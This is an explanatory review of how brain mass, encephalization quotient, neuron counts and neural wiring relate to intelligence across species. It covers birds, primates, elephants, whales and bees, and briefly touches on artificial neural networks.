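# Brain size and intelligence across species and individuals, and what the evidence says about machine intelligence

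## What is measured: brains, neurons and intelligence

Comparative neuroscience, the study of how nervous systems differ between species, has long looked for a property of the brain that correlates with intelligence. The oldest candidate is brain size, the mass or volume of the whole brain, uncorrected for body size. It is easy to measure, and fossil skulls preserve a rough record of it, but using it to rank species by intelligence gives an odd order.

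The brains of parrots and corvids (crows, ravens, jays and their relatives) weigh between about 1 and 25 grams. A chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams and a person's about 1,300. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives 4,619 grams for an African elephant. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* gives up to 8 kilograms for the sperm whale, which has the largest brain on Earth, about six times the mass of a person's. Nobody has shown that a whale reasons better than a person, and crows and parrots do as well as apes on some tests. Brain mass is therefore either the wrong measure of intelligence or needs correcting before such different animals can be compared.

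### Correcting for the body

The simplest correction for body size divides brain mass by body mass. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives a ratio of 1.86 percent for a man. But mice have about the same ratio as people, and an ant's brain can reach nearly 15 percent of its body mass, according to Carleton University's *brawn over brains*.

Small animals have the highest brain-to-body ratios because, among mammals, brain mass grows more slowly than body mass. Biologists usually describe this relation by a power law, y = ax^b, where y is brain mass, x is body mass, a is a constant and the exponent b is less than 1. If b is 2/3, an animal a thousand times heavier than another would be expected to have a brain only a hundred times heavier. Its brain-to-body ratio would then be a tenth of the smaller animal's, regardless of either animal's abilities.

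Harry Jerison, of the University of California, Los Angeles, built the power law into a better measure around 1970. His reasoning, as *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* sets it out, was that a body of a given mass needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and that any surplus is capacity for processing information. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is the actual brain mass divided by the mass that the power law predicts. In its best-known form, with both masses in grams:

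EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

For a person of 65 kilograms with a brain of 1,300 grams, raising 65,000 to the power 2/3 gives about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 grams. The EQ is 1,300/194, or 6.7. An average mammal has an EQ of 1 and a chimpanzee between 2.2 and 2.5, according to the values collected in *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization*. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain of 2,684 grams, in a species whose average body mass is 6.76 tons. The expected brain mass is then about 4,290 grams and the EQ is 0.63, which is below the average mammal's even though the whale's brain is twice the size of ours.

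EQ puts people on top, which is a large part of its appeal. But it depends heavily on the line used to predict brain size from body size. Theorists have defended an exponent of 0.67, arguing that brains scale with the body's surface, and one of 0.75, arguing that they scale with metabolic cost. From a 1-kilogram animal to a 1,000-kilogram one, the expected brain size increases 100-fold with the first exponent and 178-fold with the second. The constant also varies between fits. *Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* reports a fit to 1,309 mammal species, weighted so that families with many species did not dominate, with an exponent of 0.66 and a constant of about 0.09. On that line, our 65-kilogram person has an EQ of 9.6.

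There may be no single correct exponent. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) analysed brain and body masses for 1,504 mammals and found that the relation curves even on logarithmic scales, where a power law would be a straight line. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44 percent less per unit of body mass than in the smallest. A straight line therefore predicts too large a brain for a whale or an elephant, and an EQ calculated from it is too low for those animals.

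Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, had already rejected the universal exponent for a different reason, arguing that each group of animals has its own scaling rule. The later analysis by Venditti and colleagues is stronger on this point. A single curve fitted their data far better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals, and the orders no longer differed significantly once the curve was taken into account. Willemet also objected that EQ treats mammal brains as larger and smaller copies of one design, and this objection still holds because their proportions differ. For a given size of medulla, the lowest part of the brain, monkeys and apes have on average about twice as much neocortex (the layered outer sheet of the brain) as carnivores do, so a surplus of 50 grams may consist of different tissue in a monkey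 and a dog.

EQ also produces some rankings that are hard to believe. It places rhesus monkeys above gorillas, as BuzzFeed News' *does brain size matter* notes, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites capuchin monkeys and gorillas as a pair that EQ and cognitive ability rank in opposite orders. An animal's EQ also falls when it gains weight, even though its brain hasn't changed. In *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, Minervini, Accogli and colleagues (2016) calculated an EQ of 0.38 for adult pigs raised for meat, while other tables give 0.6.

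Specialists have responded with more corrections. Lefebvre (2012) counted 26 different measures of encephalization in studies of primates alone. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, found that different ways of allowing for body size gave different results when they tested what had driven the evolution of primate cognition. Van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, proposed starting from cognition instead and looking for the line that relates brain size to body size among animals of the same build and equal cognitive ability. This requires a reliable measure of cognitive ability, which is harder to develop than a correction for body size.

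### Counting neurons

Another response is to count neurons instead of weighing brains. Brains work through neurons, cells that receive and send electrical signals, and through synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next. A neuron count is the number of neurons in a brain or in a named part of it.

For decades the standard technique for counting brain cells was stereology, in which researchers count the cells in a sample of thin slices and scale up. Brain tissue varies so much from place to place that the sampling has to be elaborate. Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005), in *Isotropic Fractionator*, avoided this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform (isotropic) soup, so that any drop is a fair sample.

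*The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes how to count the cells and neurons in brain tissue. The researcher soaks the brain in a fixative for two to four weeks to toughen the cell nuclei, then cuts out the part of interest and grinds it in detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. The researcher adds a blue fluorescent dye that binds to DNA and makes every nucleus visible, shakes the suspension, and counts the nuclei in four tiny samples. If a ten-thousandth of a millilitre holds 100 nuclei on average, a millilitre holds a million, and 40 millilitres of suspension hold 40 million. The method's only assumption is that every cell has one nucleus, so the tissue had 40 million cells. The researcher then stains the nuclei for NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons and of no other brain cells. If 60 percent of the nuclei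 take up the stain, the tissue had 24 million neurons.

The count can miss neurons that lack NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, although *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too few to affect totals. Grinding can also break nuclei and lower the count, according to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. But *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that the fractionator, an automated version of it and stereology gave matching results for the visual cortex of a chimpanzee. The results for the cortex of the minke whale did not match. An earlier stereological study estimated 12.8 billion neurons, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, using the fractionator, estimated 3.2 billion. They attribute the difference to thin sampling in the older study. Their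 own figure comes from doubling the count for half the brain of one animal, and Herculano-Houzel is a co-author, but they counted every block of that half, which is a good reason to prefer their figure.

Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. For half a century, neuroscientists believed it was about 100 billion, as *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) recounts. Counts made with the fractionator then lowered the figure to 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reexamined the data, which came from nine brains. Four, all from men, averaged 86 billion neurons. The other five, all from elderly women, averaged 67 billion, and the highest count among them was below the lowest among the men. Neither sex nor age clearly accounts for the gap, and Goriely concludes that the true average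 could lie anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

A neuron count for the whole brain can also mislead, because different parts do different work. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, mainly serves movement. Its neurons are small and tightly packed, and it holds most of the neurons in a human brain and 97.5 percent of those in an African elephant's. Researchers interested in intelligence look at the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's forebrain, most of which has six layers of cells. Birds lack this sheet, but both birds and mammals have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. In birds it does comparable work, with its neurons mostly in clusters. A fair comparison between a crow and a monkey therefore uses the pallium of each.

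Even a perfect count from the fractionator would not show how many synapses each neuron has, which neurons they connect, or how fast signals travel between them. Two brains with identical counts could be wired quite differently. *Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, points out that grinding the tissue destroys all information about how the cells were arranged.

### Measuring intelligence

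Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarise a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to people, and report no consensus on what intelligence is. They take their working definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected at least 71 definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. No experiment measures this ability directly, so each field uses its own substitute.

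Researchers who test captive animals often use a battery, a fixed set of tasks such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities or following another's gaze. Field biologists count published reports of innovation, meaning a species doing something new in the wild, such as eating an unfamiliar food or using a tool. They adjust the count for how closely people have watched that species. Others rely on a single test of self-control. In a common version, the animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it.

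All of these measures also reflect things other than intelligence. Gogola and colleagues observe that ferrets do not use their paws for complex handling, so a ferret could fail a tool task because of its anatomy. The self-control test measures one narrow skill, which a species may have or lack because of how it feeds.

Intelligence tests are much better for people than for other animals. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor, or g. IQ tests measure g more or less well, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15. But an IQ only compares a person with other people. No scale yet measures both people and crows, and a finding about differences within one species need not apply to differences between species.

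Researchers in both literatures report their results as correlations. The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities vary together, from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. The correlation between brain volume and IQ is roughly 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ (0.24² = 0.058). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6, which is 0.24 × 15 points above the mean of 100. IQ still varies among people with that brain volume, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

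The slope, unlike the correlation, is the average change in one quantity for a given change in the other, such as IQ points per 100 millilitres of brain volume. A slope can be steep even when the correlation is weak, if many other influences scatter people widely around the line.

### From brains to machines

The machines discussed here are artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nervous systems. A network's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and writers often compare a parameter to a synapse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and training compute is the total number used to train a network. A brain's FLOP/s can't be measured directly, so any figure is an estimate that depends on assumptions about what a neuron or synapse does.

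There are two competing views about what predicts intelligence better than brain mass. One, which Herculano-Houzel has done most to develop, is that the most direct predictor of what an animal can do is the number of neurons in its cortex or, in birds, the pallium. The other gives more weight to wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which, how strongly and how fast. Its supporters can point to crows, whose working memory circuits Gogola and colleagues report are similar to those of primates, although the two kinds of brain evolved separately and look quite different. Expectations about machines divide in a similar way, between adding parameters and computation and finding a better design that uses the same amount. Even if one of the two views is right about animals, it remains an open question whether evidence from brains can show how much computation general intelligence needs.

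## The view that the number of neurons is what counts

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, and Pavel Němec, a zoologist at Charles University in Prague, have led the argument for counting neurons. They start from the premise that neurons are the brain's basic information-processing units. Brain mass would be a fair substitute for a neuron count if neurons had the same size and density in every animal. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* notes that comparative studies long relied on volume in a similar way, but counts made with the isotropic fractionator showed that the relation between size and neuron number differs among groups of mammals.

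### How neuron number changes with brain mass

A neuronal scaling rule relates the mass of a brain, or of a part of one, to the number of neurons in it across a group of related species. Like the rule for brain and body mass, it is a power law:

brain mass = c × (number of neurons)^d

c and d are constants for the group. If d is 1, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs twice as much, and the average neuron stays the same size. If d is greater than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons, because larger brains have larger neurons. A neuron's size includes both its cell body and the fibres that connect it to other neurons.

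Herculano-Houzel's group reports that brain mass scales as the number of neurons raised to a power of about 1.55 in rodents and about 1 in primates. A rodent brain that becomes ten times heavier therefore has 10^(1/1.55), or 4.4, times as many neurons, and each neuron takes up 2.3 times as much tissue on average. A primate brain that becomes ten times heavier has ten times as many neurons. After another tenfold increase in mass, the rodent brain has about 20 times its original number of neurons and the primate brain has 100 times. If the two brains started with the same mass and the same number of neurons, they would still weigh the same, but the primate brain would have about five times as many neurons.

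The usual explanation for the rodent pattern is that neurons in a larger brain have to connect over longer distances, so they need longer fibres, which take up space. Primates largely avoid this problem, and they seem to be unusual among mammals in doing so. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that rodents and rabbits share scaling rules with artiodactyls (cattle, pigs, deer and their relatives) and afrotherians (elephants and their relatives), to which they are only distantly related. Primates are more closely related to rodents than either of those groups is, but follow a markedly different rule.

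The rules also hold in animals with very large brains. Whales share ancestry with hoofed mammals, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that a minke whale's cortex has about as many neurons as the artiodactyl rule predicts for its mass. The human cortex has half the mass of the whale's but five times the neurons, which is about as many as the primate rule predicts. By neuron count, the human brain is therefore a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain.

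But a rule that holds between species may fail within one. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that among 19 male mice of the same age, those with larger brains did not have more neurons. So it would be risky to infer differences in neuron number between people from differences in their brain volume.

### Birds

Birds are the strongest evidence for this view, because they have very small brains but complex behaviour. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the fractionator to count neurons separately in the pallium and the other major parts of the brain in 28 bird species, from the zebra finch to the emu.

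Olkowicz and colleagues report that the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. They had two to four times as many as rodent brains, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). Parrots and corvids also had an unusually high proportion of their neurons in the pallium, which multiplies their advantage there. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) compares the rook, a kind of crow, with the marmoset, a small monkey with a brain of about the same size. The rook has more than three times as many neurons in its pallium as the marmoset has in its cortex.

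As in primates, a parrot or songbird brain that is twice as heavy has about twice as many neurons, but birds' neurons are packed much more densely. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that most of a bird's neurons stay small and connect only to their neighbours, while a small proportion grow large enough to carry signals over long distances, so the average neuron can stay small even as the brain grows.

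The table gives approximate brain masses and neuron counts for two birds, three primates and the African elephant, in order of brain mass.

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the pallium or cortex (billions) | Share in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 27% |
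| Chimpanzee | 400 | 28 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Human | 1,300 | 86 | 16.3 | 19% |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 | 5.6 | 2% |

A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, though its brain weighs about a quarter as much. Elephants have heavier brains than humans and more neurons in total, but humans have more neurons in the cortex.

Some of these numbers are much less certain than others. The chimpanzee's total is an estimate, and its cortical figure comes from a single hemisphere. For people, *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex. Within each study, individuals differed by at least a factor of two. Even the lowest average is above the chimpanzee's figure, so the order in the table is more certain than the size of the gaps.

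The table also shows why it is hard to infer intelligence directly from a neuron count. Güntürkün and colleagues regard corvids and apes as equals on the tests both have taken, yet a chimpanzee has six times as many cortical neurons as a raven has pallial ones. They suggest that neuron number may limit what a brain can do without determining how well it performs, and that extra neurons may make learning faster and more flexible. According to Vanderbilt University, Herculano-Houzel herself acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had firmly established the link between neuron count and intelligence. Evidence for the link has grown since then. For example, *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds* (2022) reports that species with more pallial neurons tend to innovate more.

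### Which neurons count

To test their view on a brain larger than ours, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports about three times as many neurons as a person has, so the elephant should be about three times as capable as a person if the total were what mattered. Nearly all of those neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a person's but held only a third as many neurons.

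The elephant's cortex has so few neurons because they are so large. A milligram of its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, holds about 3,700 neurons, compared with about 21,500 in a person and 122,000 in a mouse. The researchers infer that an elephant's cortical neurons, including all their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. The number of neurons is what the scaling rule for afrotherians predicts for a cortex of that mass. The elephant's cerebellum is exceptional, with 45 times as many neurons as the cortex, compared with about four times as many in most mammals that Herculano-Houzel had studied.

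The researchers conclude that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, not the whole brain. This fits the data but changes the hypothesis. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best correlate of cognitive ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, an elephant, with about 256 billion neurons, would rank above a person, with about 85 billion. Because the cerebellum was excluded only after this result, the elephant is weaker evidence for the new hypothesis than it would be if the cerebellum had been excluded in advance.

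There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons. In other mammals, the cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together, which suggests that they work as a pair. The elephant's cerebellum has far more neurons than its cortex would require, so the extra ones probably process signals from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that these signals involve the trunk, which needs very fine control, and communication by sounds too low for people to hear. They did not trace the connections to confirm this. Counting only cortical neurons does at least put the elephant in a believable position, above the macaque and a little below the chimpanzee.

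*High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) narrowed the hypothesis further, from the whole pallium to its associative areas. These areas combine information, while other parts of the pallium mainly handle sensory input or control movement. In birds, the main associative areas are the mesopallium and the nidopallium. The researchers compared three corvids (carrion crows, hooded crows and rooks) with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. They studied four birds of each species and counted the neurons in one hemisphere of each brain.

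The ostrich was the important comparison because it has the largest brain of any bird but no reputation for intelligence. Its pallium weighed 7.5 grams per hemisphere, compared with about 2 grams in the corvids, but held only about 208 million neurons, compared with their 302 to 409 million. In the two associative areas together, the ostrich had 124 million neurons and the corvids had 238 to 330 million. The ostrich and the corvids had about the same number in the hyperpallium, which handles sensation and movement.

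These results show that mass can be a misleading guide to neuron number, since the ostrich has more than three times as much pallium as a crow but fewer neurons in it. They are weaker evidence that associative neurons matter more than pallial neurons in general. The corvids had more of both, although only the rook had statistically significantly more pallial neurons in total than the ostrich. Corvids, pigeons and chickens also distributed their neurons across the forebrain in similar proportions, so only the ostrich helps to separate the two hypotheses. Ströckens and colleagues did not test the birds' behaviour. The counts look reliable, since doubling the rook's figure gives 817 million pallial neurons, close to the 820 million that Olkowicz and colleagues had found.

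### Four increases in 300 million years

Crows and monkeys could have inherited their large numbers of neurons from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. To find out which, researchers needed counts from reptiles, because birds are more closely related to reptiles than to mammals. Until recently they had counts for only four reptile species. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) added counts for 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 species of birds. Combined with earlier counts, the data covered 251 species of amniotes, the group made up of reptiles, birds and mammals.

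Reptiles have few neurons for their body size. A bird's brain is on average about six times as heavy as expected for a reptile of the same body mass, and a mammal's about eight times. But both have about 20 times as many neurons, because their brains are larger and also pack neurons more densely. In the most extreme comparison, a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 80 million neurons in its brain, half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs 4.5 grams.

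The researchers then placed the counts on a family tree and fitted a statistical model that searched for branches where the scaling rule had changed. They did not tell the model where to look. It found four major increases in more than 300 million years:

- at the origin of mammals
- at the origin of birds
- in the core land birds, a group that includes hawks, owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds
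- in monkeys and apes

Core land birds have statistically similar rules to monkeys and apes for how neuron number scales with whole-brain size, and the remaining birds have similar rules to the remaining mammals. Reptiles show no such increases in neuron number, so the high counts must have evolved separately in birds and mammals. This strengthens the neuron-count view, because the two groups with the best-known examples of animal intelligence both evolved large numbers of forebrain neurons, despite having quite different brain layouts.

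Kverková and colleagues call the four increases stepping stones towards intelligence, but this is an interpretation, since they compared anatomy, not behaviour. Their data also complicate the view that only neurons in the cortex count. Most of the difference in neuron number between reptiles and warm-blooded animals comes from the cerebellum, where birds have about 45 times and mammals about 69 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass. In the forebrain, birds have only 17 times as many and mammals 9 times. The later increase in core land birds fits that view better, because it added neurons to the forebrain without a matching gain in the cerebellum.

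The study also suggests why relative brain size (brain size corrected for body size) might predict intelligence better in birds than in mammals. Bird species with relatively large brains also tend to have more neurons than expected for a brain of that mass, so relative brain size is an indirect measure of neuron number. Primates show the same pattern, but mammals as a whole do not.

### The cost of dense brains

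Neurons use a lot of energy even when an animal is at rest, so an animal with twice as many neurons would probably need more food. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates. The result varied by only 40 percent, although the brains differed greatly in size. The amount of energy a brain uses in these mammals therefore depends mainly on its number of neurons. If bird neurons used the same amount of energy, a crow's brain would use about twice as much as a primate brain of the same mass.

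Von Eugen and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, tested this in pigeons. They injected the birds with a radioactive form of glucose, measured how much the brain took up with a PET scanner, and divided the result by the number of neurons. In awake pigeons, each neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammal's. At that rate, a bird brain with twice as many neurons as a primate brain would need only about two-thirds as much energy. Crow and parrot neurons may use equally little, but the measurement comes from pigeons, whose neurons are less densely packed.

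Lower energy use per neuron would help to explain why birds can support more neurons than mammals of the same size, but not why both can support so many more than reptiles. Kverková and colleagues suggest that the reason is warm blood. Extra neurons add proportionally little to the energy use of an animal that already burns a great deal to keep warm, but they add a lot to that of a reptile, which survives by saving energy. One of their examples is the naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its temperature, whose forebrain has a density of neurons comparable to a reptile's.

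### Adding speed to the count

A count treats a neuron in an elephant as equal to a neuron in a crow, although signals in the elephant's brain have much further to travel. Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They call it information processing capacity, and it combines four properties of the cortex or pallium:

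- the number of neurons
- packing density, or how many neurons fit in a given volume
- the distance between neurons
- conduction velocity, the speed at which signals travel along the fibres

The last two determine delay, because the time a signal takes equals distance divided by speed. A brain with shorter distances or faster fibres can therefore complete more processing steps per second. If neurons are spread evenly, the distance between neighbours is inversely proportional to the cube root of density, so an eightfold increase in density halves it. The counts above imply that neighbouring neurons in an elephant's cortex are about 1.8 times as far apart as in ours. Ströckens and colleagues found about 156,000 neurons per milligram in the carrion crow's pallium, which implies that neighbouring neurons there are about half as far apart as in the human cortex.

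Dicke and Roth rank people highest on this measure, followed by the great apes and then monkeys. They rank elephants and whales much lower because these animals have a thin cortex with widely spaced neurons and slow fibres. They suggest that small, closely packed neurons might explain how the small brains of corvids and parrots support high intelligence. Speed could therefore account for part of the sixfold gap between ravens and chimpanzees that neuron number leaves unexplained.

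The measure is more realistic than a simple count, but it is also harder to test. Packing density and distance are nearly the same property, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence. With several properties to combine and only a few broad groups of animals to rank, many different combinations would fit the intelligence ranking, which is itself partly a matter of judgement. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012), an earlier paper by the same authors, also included the number of synapses, which makes the measure depend on how neurons connect as well as how many there are.

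Leading advocates of counting neurons accept much of this. Kverková and colleagues write that a brain's capacity also depends on its connections, the distances between its neurons and how fast its fibres carry signals. Much of the appeal of neuron number is practical, since the fractionator has let researchers measure it in hundreds of species.

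## The view that wiring matters more than size

Some researchers think neuron count is a poor predictor of what an animal can do, because the same number of neurons can do quite different work depending on how they connect. They focus instead on circuits, which are groups of neurons that are connected to do a particular job.

*Are bigger brains better?* (2009), by Lars Chittka, a behavioural ecologist at Queen Mary University of London, and the biologist Jeremy Niven, is the best-known case for this view. Their argument starts from insects. A bee has about a million neurons, while a raven has more than a thousand times as many in its pallium alone. If bees can do things that people associate with large brains, those things do not require many neurons.

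### What bees can learn

Much of the evidence concerns counting, which Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues (2018) review in *Counting insects*. In 1995, Chittka and Geiger trained honeybees to fly along a row of large yellow tents to a feeder 262.5 metres from their hive, between the third and fourth tents. They then moved the tents closer together, so that a bee flying the usual distance would pass four, and put a second feeder between the third and fourth. About three-quarters of the bees flew the usual distance, but a quarter stopped after three tents.

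Most bees therefore went by distance. A later flight-tunnel experiment removed that cue by changing the spacing of the landmarks every five minutes. Bees still learned to look for food after a given number of landmarks, up to a limit of four, and they continued to use that number when the landmarks changed from stripes to discs.

Another team showed honeybees a pattern of two or three dots and rewarded them for choosing the arm of a Y-shaped maze marked with the same number of items. The bees still chose correctly when the colour, shape and arrangement of the items changed, so they had not just memorised a picture. But they could not match a pattern of four, or tell four items from six.

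Bumblebees have also learned a task they are unlikely to meet in nature. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle box with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab that blocked a red one, then push the red tab to turn the lid. Moving the blue tab brought no reward, which made this step hard to learn by trial and error.

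The researchers first gave three colonies closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box. The researchers then trained a few bees as demonstrators. Training took about two days per bee and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. They paired these demonstrators with 15 untrained bees for up to 13 hours of foraging. Five untrained bees learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step. Bridges and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that any non-human animal could learn from others something it could not work out alone.

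In their own explanation, the bees could have learned by simple association. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and none of the five bees paired with them learned. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, and five of the ten bees paired with them learned. Squeezing merges the two steps, so a bee following close behind could link the whole movement to the sugar without deliberately imitating the demonstrator or understanding how the box worked.

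### Counting with four neurons

These experiments show what a million neurons can do, but the circuit responsible for any one task may be much smaller. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, modelled a circuit that estimates how many items a pattern contains. Its four artificial neurons work as follows:

- A brightness neuron responds whenever the light reaching the bee's eye changes, as it does when the bee flies over the edge of a dark shape.
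- A recent-change neuron receives a strong signal from the brightness neuron, so any change drives it close to its maximum.
- A tally neuron receives a weak signal from the brightness neuron, so its activity builds up gradually as the bee passes more shapes.
- An evaluation neuron subtracts the tally from the recent-change signal.

The recent-change and tally neurons also send signals back to themselves, which keeps them active for a while after the change that triggered them and gives the circuit a short memory. The evaluation starts high and falls as the bee passes more items. To choose two items over four, the bee only needs to leave if the evaluation drops below a threshold and land if it finishes inspecting the pattern before that happens. To choose the larger number, it reverses the rule.

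This model depends on how the bee flies. Bees inspect patterns from a centimetre or two away, where the model's brightness neuron covers a patch no more than 2.3 centimetres across. Flying over the items one at a time turns a picture into a sequence of changes in brightness, which is much easier to process. An older model described by Skorupski and colleagues did similar work, estimating numbers up to five, but it needed 530 units, more than a hundred times as many, because it processed the whole image at once.

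Real bees appear to inspect items this way. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (2020) analysed video of bumblebees choosing between patterns. The bees flew over the items one by one, took longer when there were more, and returned to an earlier item less than 1 percent of the time.

Vasas and Chittka's four-neuron model reproduced honeybees' choices in a task where they had to pick the pattern with fewer items, including when that pattern was empty. The four neurons only do the counting. The bee also has to steer from item to item and remember which ones it has visited, which the model leaves out. Vasas and Chittka expect a real circuit to need tens of neurons to cope with noise, and whether bees have such a circuit is unknown. The model can be tested, because it predicts that bees cannot learn to choose the middle of three numbers.

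Similar shortcuts may explain how insects appear to learn abstract concepts. Bees can learn to choose patterns in which one shape is above another. This seems to require understanding spatial relations, but their flight paths suggest they may inspect only the bottom of each pattern and check whether the familiar reference shape is there. Skorupski and colleagues also describe a network with eight simple feature detectors that could distinguish many of the complicated images used in honeybee experiments.

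Some animals that appear to count may be responding to something other than number. Patterns with more shapes usually have more edge and alternate more often between light and dark. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) trained 20 honeybees to choose patterns with either more or fewer shapes, using the images from the earlier study with the empty pattern. The bees followed the rule 71 percent of the time when tested with a new shape. When patterns had equal numbers of shapes but different amounts of edge and alternation, about two-thirds of the bees' choices followed those cues. When the cues conflicted with number, only 37 percent of choices followed number.

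MaBouDi and colleagues also built a nine-neuron network that responded only to the alternation between light and dark. It reproduced the earlier study's results without processing number. Other researchers still think bees have a sense of number. In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022), bees trained on one number saw two identical patterns showing a different number. Whether they preferred the left or the right pattern depended on the number they had been trained on. The researchers argue that this design rules out other visual cues as the explanation.

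A very small network is enough to produce the behaviour under either explanation, so the dispute only partly affects the argument about brain size. But if the sceptics are right, the behaviour is less impressive, and so is weaker evidence that a small brain can support advanced thought.

### What extra neurons may provide

Some animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies, even though small circuits can do so much and neurons use a lot of energy. Larger animals need larger neurons, and their bigger muscles take more and bigger nerves to control.

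Chittka and Niven also argue that large brains contain many more copies of the same circuits. The extra copies make the senses more precise, add detail to what an animal perceives, and let it process more things at once and store more. Chittka and Niven doubt that they produce entirely new kinds of behaviour. In an interview for Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* (2009), Chittka compared larger brains to bigger hard drives.

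There is good evidence that brains differ in how much they can process at once. Skorupski and colleagues describe an experiment in which all the bumblebees learned to detect a simple bar shown for only 25 milliseconds. All of them learned to tell a spider shape from a circle when they had unlimited time, but only one did when the image lasted 100 milliseconds. People and monkeys can recognise small numbers of items at a glance, while bees seem to have to scan them.

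Memory may follow a similar pattern. Bees and people both seem to hold about four items in mind at once. Skorupski and colleagues suggest that this limit comes from the timing of neural signals, which is similar in insects and mammals. On one theory, the brain keeps items separate by having the neurons for each item fire at slightly different moments, and only a few groups can do this before their signals blur together. A larger brain could use more neurons for each item, and so remember it in more detail, without holding more items. This is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree about the theory behind it.

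Pigeons offer a test of the general idea because ravens have 17 times as many pallial neurons. If extra neurons mainly add speed and capacity, pigeons should manage the same tasks as cleverer animals but learn them more slowly. Güntürkün and colleagues found this pattern in three of the five kinds of task they reviewed in their 2017 comparison with apes. In one, researchers trained pigeons to put patterns of one to three items in ascending order and then tested them on larger numbers. The pigeons did as well as monkeys but needed many more trials to learn. They also matched monkeys in short-term memory and in telling written English words from other strings of letters.

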